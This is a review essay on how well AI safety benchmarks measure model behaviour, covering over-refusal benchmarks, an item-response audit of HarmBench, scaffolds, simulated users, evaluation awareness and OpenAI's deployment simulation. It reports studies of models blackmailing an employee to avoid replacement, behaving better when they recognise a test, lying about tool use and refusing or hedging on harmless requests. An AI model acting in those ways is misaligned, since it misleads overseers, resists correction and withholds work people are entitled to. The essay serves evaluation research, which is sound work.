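Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model answers harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Their designers wanted to catch a fault that can raise scores on ordinary refusal benchmarks, and they expected models that refuse more harmful requests to refuse more harmless ones too. As expected, Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between the two kinds of benchmark. They also found that OR-Bench scores were much closer to scores on other over-refusal benchmarks than to scores for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by 0.52 to 0.62.

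It is less clear whether over-refusal is a separate trait or the opposite end of the same one. Desai and colleagues compared how well one shared trait and two separate traits predicted models' responses on pairs of benchmarks. Separate traits improved predictions most when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark. But their single-trait model assumed that an AI model with more of the trait does better on both benchmarks. It would have failed even if both measured strictness perfectly, because strict models would do well on the refusal benchmark and badly on the over-refusal one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed the same trait to raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. They placed a hard version of OR-Bench on the same dimension as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

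On either interpretation, a refusal score should be reported with an over-refusal score. The correlations are well short of −1, so some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and neither score shows this alone. The scoring rule for R-Judge has a similar weakness. A model that called every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

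### Item response theory

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether the items within one benchmark measure the same thing. Two models may fail different items because the items measure different traits, or because some items are simply harder. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, tries to separate these explanations. A common version estimates the chance that a model passes an item as:

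chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how much of the trait the model has, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with more of the trait from models with less. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. When θ is one unit above b, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. A computer estimates all three from a table of which models passed which items.

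If one trait drives the responses, a model that passes a hard item should usually pass the easier ones too. For example, a model that refuses subtle fraud requests should also refuse blatant ones. If one model refuses every request about fraud and none about violence, and another does the reverse, no ordering of the items from easy to hard can fit both models, so the benchmark must involve at least two traits.

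### The audit of HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied this method to HELM Safety. Four of its five datasets seemed to measure what they call "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Three of the four were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, so they contained too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67 and was not saturated.

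The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items of three types: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each predicted the hidden ones. Log-loss is lower when a statistical model gives a higher probability to the actual result. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every item would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table shows each log-loss as the typical probability (a geometric mean) given to the actual result.

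| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, with difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, with difficulty only | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, with difficulty, discrimination and a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The basic one-trait model's log-loss of 0.470 overstates the case against a single trait. The difficulty-only model is a special case of the basic model, so the basic model should be able to do at least as well. It probably did worse because it had to estimate a discrimination for every item from only 81 AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the same problem with a larger set of AI models. When they fitted HarmBench results from half of that set without extra constraints, the 25 items that seemed most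 discriminating kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other half.

The fairer comparison is between the best one-trait model (0.322) and the three-trait model (0.258). The three-trait model was better in all five random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench scores don't isolate a single tendency to refuse.

Much of the difference comes from the copyright requests. Whether a model reproduces a song depends partly on whether it memorised the lyrics, so a model can pass without declining anything. The estimated trait for copyright correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two traits, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. When Stewart and colleagues repeated part of the analysis without the copyright items, separate traits for direct and embedded requests still predicted slightly better than a single trait, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. A HarmBench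 score without copyright items would therefore come much closer to measuring one tendency, though not perfectly.

The labels may also have contributed to the separation. Two LLM judges assigned the pass/fail labels, and Zhang's experiment showed that copyright verdicts on HarmBench depend unusually heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt.

The audit also tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated level of refusal were equally likely to pass each item. They differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of request, the main test found a difference on only one item. The simplest explanation is that two companies' models can have the same overall level of refusal but refuse different things, for instance if one company's models are stricter about copyright and laxer about hacking. But matching on narrower scores can also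 hide real differences, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

Other evidence favours a single trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. Its main evidence is a ratio of 7.37, which measures how far one dimension dominates the rest. It also cites a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin score of 0.942, but that test shows whether data suit factor analysis, not how many traits they contain. The two studies can be reconciled, because a strong general tendency to refuse can exist alongside smaller differences between types of request, and a benchmark that includes tests of memorisation will make those differences larger.

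Saturation creates a different problem for the overall HELM Safety score. A pass rate of 0.93 is good evidence that most of these models refuse the requests in that dataset, and a weaker model might still fail many of them. But a dataset that nearly every model passes can't do much to distinguish between them. Most of the differences between models on HELM Safety's four refusal datasets must therefore come from HarmBench, where a quarter of the items concern copyright. Beyond safety, Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

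### Safety as a composite

Safety may not be meant as a single trait. Doctors use the Apgar score to assess newborn babies, giving up to two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. They don't expect the five to measure the same thing, and the total is useful because each one matters. Desai and colleagues raise this example as a limit on their own method, since weak correlations among the parts of such a score are not a fault. A model's resistance to fraud, fairness and truthfulness could be parts of safety in the same way.

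This is a good defence of a total that claims only to summarise several kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't help a benchmark that claims to measure one tendency, such as refusal. It also makes content evidence more important. Dropping two of ten items that all reflect one trait makes the measurement less precise, but leaving breathing out of an Apgar score would make it a different and worse score.

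The weights in a composite score also need justification. In the example below, two benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a third tests whether it is willing to answer harmless ones. The first two give almost the same results, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark A | 95% | 85% |
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark B | 95% | 85% |
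| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 88% |
| Average of benchmark A and harmless requests | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Average of all three | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Benchmark B adds almost no new information, but including it puts the first model ahead. A plain average weights each benchmark equally, so here refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total.

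A total score still has several uses despite these objections. It can support the claim that one model passed more of a particular set of tests than another, under weights that the reader can inspect. A company can also track the total across versions of a model, so that a sudden fall prompts engineers to look at the separate scores. And if the weights match how often each kind of request occurs in real use, as Yu and colleagues propose, the total can help estimate the overall failure rate.

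A high total can't show that a model is safe in any particular respect. With five equally weighted parts, a model could score 80% overall and zero on one part. Two models with equal totals therefore aren't interchangeable. A high total is also weak evidence about a kind of harm that none of the parts covers. A bank choosing a customer-service bot would learn more from the fraud score alone than from the total, even if the fraud score came from far fewer items.

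Correlations among the parts of a composite score can't validate it, because nobody claims those correlations should be high. Doctors can check an Apgar score by seeing whether babies with low totals need more care. The equivalent check for a safety total is whether models with low totals cause more trouble once people use them.

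## How test conditions differ from real use

A benchmark can measure the right trait and still be a poor guide to deployment, because a model may behave differently when the conditions change. In the invented benchmark, a model answers one typed request for a fraudulent text message. In a bank's customer-service bot, the same model would read account records, exchange many messages with a customer and perhaps send texts itself. Raters label only what the model did in the test, so their agreement can't show what it would do in deployment.

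### Answer format

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a computer can score the answers with a fixed rule. Users rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Sixty of the questions came from BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks, for example, whether Maria or John is strong. Each model answered every question twice in each format, once directly and once through software that combined several answers, so BBQ produced 600 responses per format.

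The models gave safe answers to 94.3% of the multiple-choice BBQ questions and 99.2% of the open ones. The October 2026 paper replaces the multiple-choice figure of 83% from Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), reducing the gap from 16.2 percentage points to 4.8. The smaller gap is still important because both rates are close to 100%. Out of 600 answers in each format, the models failed 34 times on multiple-choice questions and 5 times on open ones, so a reader who saw only the failure rates might think they came from very different models.

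The two formats were also scored differently. A fixed rule extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge read the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could have produced the gap. The earlier post argued against this using two control tests. Open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower than multiple-choice scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and almost the same on factual questions about AI. A judge that was lenient about everything would have raised the open-ended scores on both tests. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on BBQ and strict on MMLU.

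An LLM also audited 30 of the open BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly marked safe. However, a sample of 30 could contain no errors even if the true error rate were almost 10%, and a rate of about 5% would explain the whole gap. The October paper acknowledges that the gap reflects the entire testing procedure, not a change in the models' underlying safety.

The effect was larger for sycophancy, which the study tested with 70 questions that put social pressure on the model to give a particular opinion. The table shows how often each model resisted.

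| Model | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 resists sycophancy more often than the other models on multiple-choice questions, but Opus 4.6 does so on open questions. A company looking for the least sycophantic model would therefore pick a different one depending on the test's format. Gringras suggests that multiple choice may encourage sycophancy by showing the model the sycophantic answer, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

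An agreement statistic would not reveal these differences. When GPT-5.2 relabelled a sample of responses from the wider study, its agreement with the original labels, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for BBQ and 0.78 for sycophancy. Both values would have been just as high if nobody had tried the open questions.

### Software around the model

Companies usually build software, called a scaffold, around a model before customers use it. The scaffold controls what text the model receives and what happens to its answers. It may let the model use tools, keep notes or check its own work. Published safety scores usually come from tests of the model without a scaffold.

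In the main part of the study, Gringras compared asking questions directly with asking them through three scaffolds, using six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses. The first scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and call simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer before it became final. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent each part to the model in a separate call, and combined the results.

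| Method | Safe responses, all four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

Only map-reduce made much difference on average. Its largest effect was on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, probably because the calls working on each part of a question rarely received the answer options. The final call received them but had to choose one based on the earlier calls' work. This may be why losing the options lowered scores here, even though removing them raised scores in the format experiment, where the judge accepted any suitable answer in the model's own words.

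Gringras tested this explanation on 200 questions by restoring the answer options to every call. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, so seeing them may not account for all of the recovery. Even so, much of the apparent fall in safety seems to come from a fault in how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. Customers who never supply answer options might not encounter this fault.

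The averages also leave out large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points. But with it, Opus 4.6 resisted pressure 16.8 points less often than when asked directly, and Llama 4 resisted 18.8 points more often.

A scaffold designed to improve safety can lower a safety score. With the critic, models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions whose text doesn't supply the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose text does. In a follow-up experiment, prompts telling models to review their answers aggressively for bias pushed them towards saying that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it. These prompts lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, from a drop of 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. A bank that added a similar critic to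 its chatbot might find that the bot stereotypes customers less but refuses to state facts in the customers' own records.

Gringras built simple versions of each scaffold rather than commercial products, so the figures don't estimate the effect of any real system. Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. Even without Opus's results, map-reduce lowered the average score by 5.6 points. The study is good evidence that a scaffold can greatly affect a particular model's score on a particular benchmark, but it doesn't show that scaffolds usually have large effects.

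Two raters could agree on every direct response and still miss all of these changes, because their sample would contain no scaffolded responses. If they labelled both kinds of response, the scores for each kind would differ while the raters' agreement stayed the same.

### Describing an action and taking it

In some benchmarks, the model reads a description of a situation and states what it would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Raters would agree about the right answer almost every time. Choosing the safe action shows that the model can identify the right answer, but a much less safe model could identify it too.

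Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. Because safety is a broad tendency, they argue, a questionnaire can measure it only if the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold and that behaviour is similar enough across real situations. They concentrate on the first assumption, which they consider neglected and implausible.

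Their case rests on four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent:

- The input is different. A questionnaire presents a short description with the morally important facts in plain view, whereas an agent has to find those facts among emails, files and other material.
- The output is different. A questionnaire often offers a few fixed options, whereas an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
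- An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them, while a questionnaire usually ends after one answer.
- The scaffold changes how the model reasons, for example by giving it a memory and asking it to make plans.

Tests can differ from real use in how clearly they point out a danger. One example involves a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. In the realistic version, the news of the replacement is in one email among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire-safety policy, and nobody mentions copying or asks the model to make a moral choice. A model might answer the questionnaire well simply because the question draws attention to the danger.

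Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments. AgentHarm found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results support the argument directly because they compare similar models in the two settings.

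Other evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is weaker. Several of the studies show that agents are more capable than plain models. In one, access to tools raised accuracy on questions about dates from 3.9% to 27.3%. A more capable agent can do more damage, but these studies don't show that agents are more willing to do harm. They also point out that models often change their answers when a question is reworded. However, agents are sensitive to wording too, and researchers can average over many versions of a question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reply that averages make less sense when the answers are different actions rather than numbers. But researchers can still calculate the share of versions in which a model chooses the harmful action, which could be a useful measure.

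The main gap in the argument is that models' behaviour can differ between tests and real use and still be predictable. If every model were 20 points less safe as an agent than in a questionnaire, the questionnaire would still rank them correctly. In Wang and colleagues' results, AgentHarm scores seemed to track compliance with forbidden chat requests but not the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest that a model's compliance with harmful chat requests may predict its behaviour as an agent better than its judgements of somebody else's actions do.

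Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are more favourable to HarmBench than to questionnaires, because its outputs are directly relevant to the misuse it tests for. A model that writes a fraudulent bank message in a test has done what the test is about, whereas a model that says it would never defraud anyone has only made a prediction about itself. They accept that questionnaires could be valid for some narrow risks in chat, describe their own evidence as preliminary, and call the assumption they criticise an open empirical question. Their paper is therefore a strong case against assuming that questionnaire answers carry over to agents, but it doesn't show that they never do.

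### Simulated users

Hiring people to test a customer-service agent is slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated customers. The agent's score then depends partly on how the simulator behaves.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the retail tasks in τ-bench. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. If two companies tested their agents with different simulators, a nine-point lead might therefore come entirely from the simulators.

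Using the same simulator for every agent would make the comparison fairer, but the customers would still be unrealistic. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. These errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of hard tasks and 60% of moderate ones with real customers, but on 40% and 70% with simulated ones. With equal numbers of hard and moderate tasks, its average is 55% in both cases, so comparing the averages wouldn't reveal the errors.

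*Lost in Simulation* also found that simulated customers had habits of their own and led to different kinds of failure. According to Caban, these habits included asking more questions and being unusually polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

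Both studies measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they refused harmful requests, but the pattern suggests how simulated users could distort a safety score. Suppose a model refuses to write a fraudulent message when first asked but gives in when the user insists. A simulated user who accepts the refusal would make this model look as safe as one that never gives in. Developers can instruct the simulated user to insist, but they would still need evidence about how real fraudsters do it.

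Agreement between judges wouldn't reveal this distortion, and the judges may also share a bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that language models often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

According to the study, simulators are still valuable for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. An engineer can learn a lot from a simulated customer about whether a change broke the refund process, but the same result is much weaker evidence about how often real customers will get their refunds.

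### People using a model

Even when a test conversation is realistic, the outcome in real use also depends on what users tell the model, which parts of the answer they believe and what they do next. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or read the correct diagnosis in a list of five and choose another.

In a randomised study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify the likely conditions and decide what to do. Some had help from a language model, while a control group used any other source they liked. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group.

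Doctors who rated the answers the models gave on their own could have agreed, correctly, that nearly all of them were right. Their agreement would not have shown how little the models would help patients, and researchers had to observe the patients to find that out.

To study a possible harm, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. Some novices had a language model and others had only the internet. Among those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, this means four people against five.

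With such small numbers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the model runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices to finish, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled the success rate. It also doesn't show whether the models would help people who already have laboratory training.

Both trials measured what people achieved, not how often a model misbehaved, so they are evidence only about how deployment behaviour affects people. They also used models that are now old. The medical study tested GPT-4o and others of its generation, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer instructions, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. A more lasting lesson is that a test of what a model knows can overestimate how much it helps patients,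 and it might also overestimate how much it helps somebody who wants to do harm.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect signs that a prompt comes from a test and respond differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness".

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given a randomly chosen record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

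Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later found that tests were much easier to recognise. They collected GPT-5.2's responses to six kinds of traditional evaluation, including maths questions, coding tasks and tests of whether a model schemes against its developers. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each record as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tests and the measure were different.

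The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also made understandable mistakes on real conversations, many of which involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A benchmark of 200 blunt requests for fraudulent messages would probably be just as easy to identify.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while doing the test. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, the model explicitly considered that it was being tested, against 0.018% in real conversations. It reasoned about the oversight process more broadly in 62% and 76% of samples, against 0.12%. In the maths and coding tests, they found no explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test, although the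 detector identified nearly all of those tests. The detector's rate of almost 100% therefore measures how recognisable the tests are, not how often the model changed its behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the same study, an automated monitor judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in OpenAI's simulated deployments, which regenerate responses to real conversations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

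The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The model sorted the runs itself, and they might have differed in some other way. For instance, a model that had already decided on blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as real. The monitor's verdicts have a similar weakness, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its decision.

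If models behave better when they recognise a test, the effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model helps with 10% of fraud requests it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every item on a fraud benchmark as a test, it will help with 2% of them. If it also mistakes 5.38% of real fraud requests for tests, it will help with about 9.6% of them in deployment, nearly five times the benchmark rate. Recognising a test could also make behaviour worse if a model treats an obvious test as a game and complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

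Raters cannot detect either distortion from the responses alone. The model did refuse, so the label "safe" is correct, and more experts would only confirm it. Reading the model's reasoning sometimes helps, but only if the model mentions the test. Comparing the results with those from more realistic prompts is more informative. When Williams and colleagues used simulated deployments, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

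### How far model tests support claims about deployment

Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a general conclusion from differences like these. They argue that nobody can infer how well a deployed system will behave from tests of the model alone. They write a system's behaviour as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, which includes the users, the task and any human oversight. The paper's example is a model that gives clinical advice about drug interactions. One hospital passes questions straight to the model, while another uses a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's medical history, other medicines and allergies before it answers. Both hospitals use the same model, so any test of the model alone gives them the same score, even though the second system is considerably more careful.

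This argument is sound but limited. If two systems share a model and behave differently, a score that depends only on the model can't accurately describe both. This is true however good the benchmark is, so better prompts and more raters wouldn't help.

But the argument shows only that the model doesn't completely determine the system's behaviour, not how much the scaffold and the users matter. A benchmark score of 88% would be a very good forecast if the model refused between 86% and 90% of fraud requests under every scaffold and with every group of users, but nearly useless if the range was from 30% to 99%. Gringras's results include examples close to each case. ReAct changed the average safety score by less than one point, while map-reduce moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions by more than 16 points.

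Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 responses. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. On the prompts that left out important details, instructions to state uncertainties and suggest checks raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions.

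The coders agreed closely on this measure, with kappas of 0.92 for Claude and 0.76 for GPT-4o. The same model still scored at opposite ends of the scale under different scaffolds, which shows that consistent labels don't make a result independent of the scaffold.

The experiment provides limited evidence about deployment. The instructions told the models to do what the coders were scoring, so it isn't surprising that one of them did it. The result for GPT-4o is more surprising, but there were only 12 such prompts for each set of instructions. The paper also includes a sample conversation, which it describes as illustrative and not from the experiment, in which GPT-4o earns the full score of 2 under the same kind of instructions. This suggests that GPT-4o can respond to such instructions at least sometimes. The experiment varied the scaffold but left the context largely untested, because no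 real users took part.

A model's test score can understate or overstate how safely it will behave in deployment. Claude's score rose when the scaffold improved, and Llama 4 resisted sycophancy more often under map-reduce than when asked directly. A bank could also make its bot safer than the model inside it by using a filter to block fraudulent messages. The paper therefore goes too far in recommending that evidence from one level, such as responses to fixed prompts, be treated as only an upper bound for claims about higher levels, such as deployment. This would be true if scaffolds and users could only make behaviour worse.

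Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that model tests are the only kind that laboratories can repeat and compare on a large scale. They agree that comparison matters but reply that a convenient measurement may still be the wrong one. They propose keeping the scaffold fixed and reporting it with the score. Another objection is that companies already monitor their deployed systems, as some benchmark developers told Li and colleagues in interviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that measures such as clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. This is fair for those measures, but monitoring does bear on safety when a company searches its logs for fraudulent messages.

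How useful a model test is also depends on who makes the claim. A bank controls its own scaffold and knows roughly what its customers ask, so it can test the complete system on realistic requests. This removes much of the uncertainty about S and some of the uncertainty about C. A developer that sells access to a model has a harder problem, because its customers will build scaffolds that it never sees. It could test a varied sample of scaffolds and publish the range of scores. Customers could then see whether the model's refusal rate barely changes across scaffolds or falls by 30 points, which a single score from direct questions would not show.

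## Whether test results forecast behaviour after release

A test can differ from real use in all these ways and still forecast how a model will behave there. The direct way to check is to record a prediction before the model's release and then measure what the model does afterwards. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts rates of misbehaviour in traffic but not harm to people.

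### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with a new model. Suppose somebody asked GPT-5.2 for a payment reminder and then asked it to make the message sound as if it came from a bank. To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, the researchers keep the conversation up to the second request, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write one instead. The procedure has five steps:

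1. The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. An LLM judge labels each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The researchers freeze the judge's instructions, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
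5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Predicting behaviour after release from a benchmark score requires a further assumption, such as how often users make the kind of request the benchmark contains. A rate measured by simulating deployment on a sample of real conversations needs less adjustment, because the sample already contains each kind of request about as often as users make it. Real conversations also contain few of the signs that models use to recognise a test.

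The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. If GPT-5.2 refused the bank message and the user gave up, replaying the conversation can't show what that user would have asked of a more compliant model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates didn't meaningfully improve.

The data consisted of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents, access through other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results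 don't describe those uses.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search. The published results compare forecasts with outcomes in all 20 categories for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes 60 pairs of forecast and outcome.

### Successes and failures for GPT-5.4

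The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
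| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

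Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found it. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

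To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. If the forecasts had failed only because people asked GPT-5.4 different things from GPT-5.2, the rates in the regenerated replies would have matched the real ones. They didn't match for the categories with the largest errors, so the main cause must lie in the simulated environment, such as the software that ran the model or the tools it could use. Without this problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from the real service, and they have since corrected this. But the 2.5× figure is a calculation about a past release, so it can't show that the next forecasts will be as accurate.

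Agents are harder to test because they may call hundreds of tools in one task. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat those calls on live systems, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When a detector model was given a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had the least information, the detector was wrong only 11.6% of the time. However, both models were based on GPT-5.4, so they might miss the same unrealistic details.

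### Comparison with assuming no change

A forecast is useful only if it beats one that takes less work. The easiest forecast assumes that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared this forecast with a simulation, using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed counts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. They found no evidence that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.6567).

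OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× for its forecasts, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error of about 1.5× both for the simulation and for assuming no change.

This result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for the simulation, because 20 categories are too few to detect one and a few common misbehaviours dominate the average score. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts. Correcting a typo in the old rate for fabricated facts moved the simulation from slightly ahead to slightly behind. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would still have been marginally worse on average.

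The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine. Developers care most about large changes, but looking only at those 11 categories favours the simulation, because they are the ones where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5×, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

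The researchers registered a set of forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The results above use the April forecasts. Registering them before seeing the outcomes protects against adjusting them to fit. However, only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption or forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests.

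### How a correlation can be high without forecasting change

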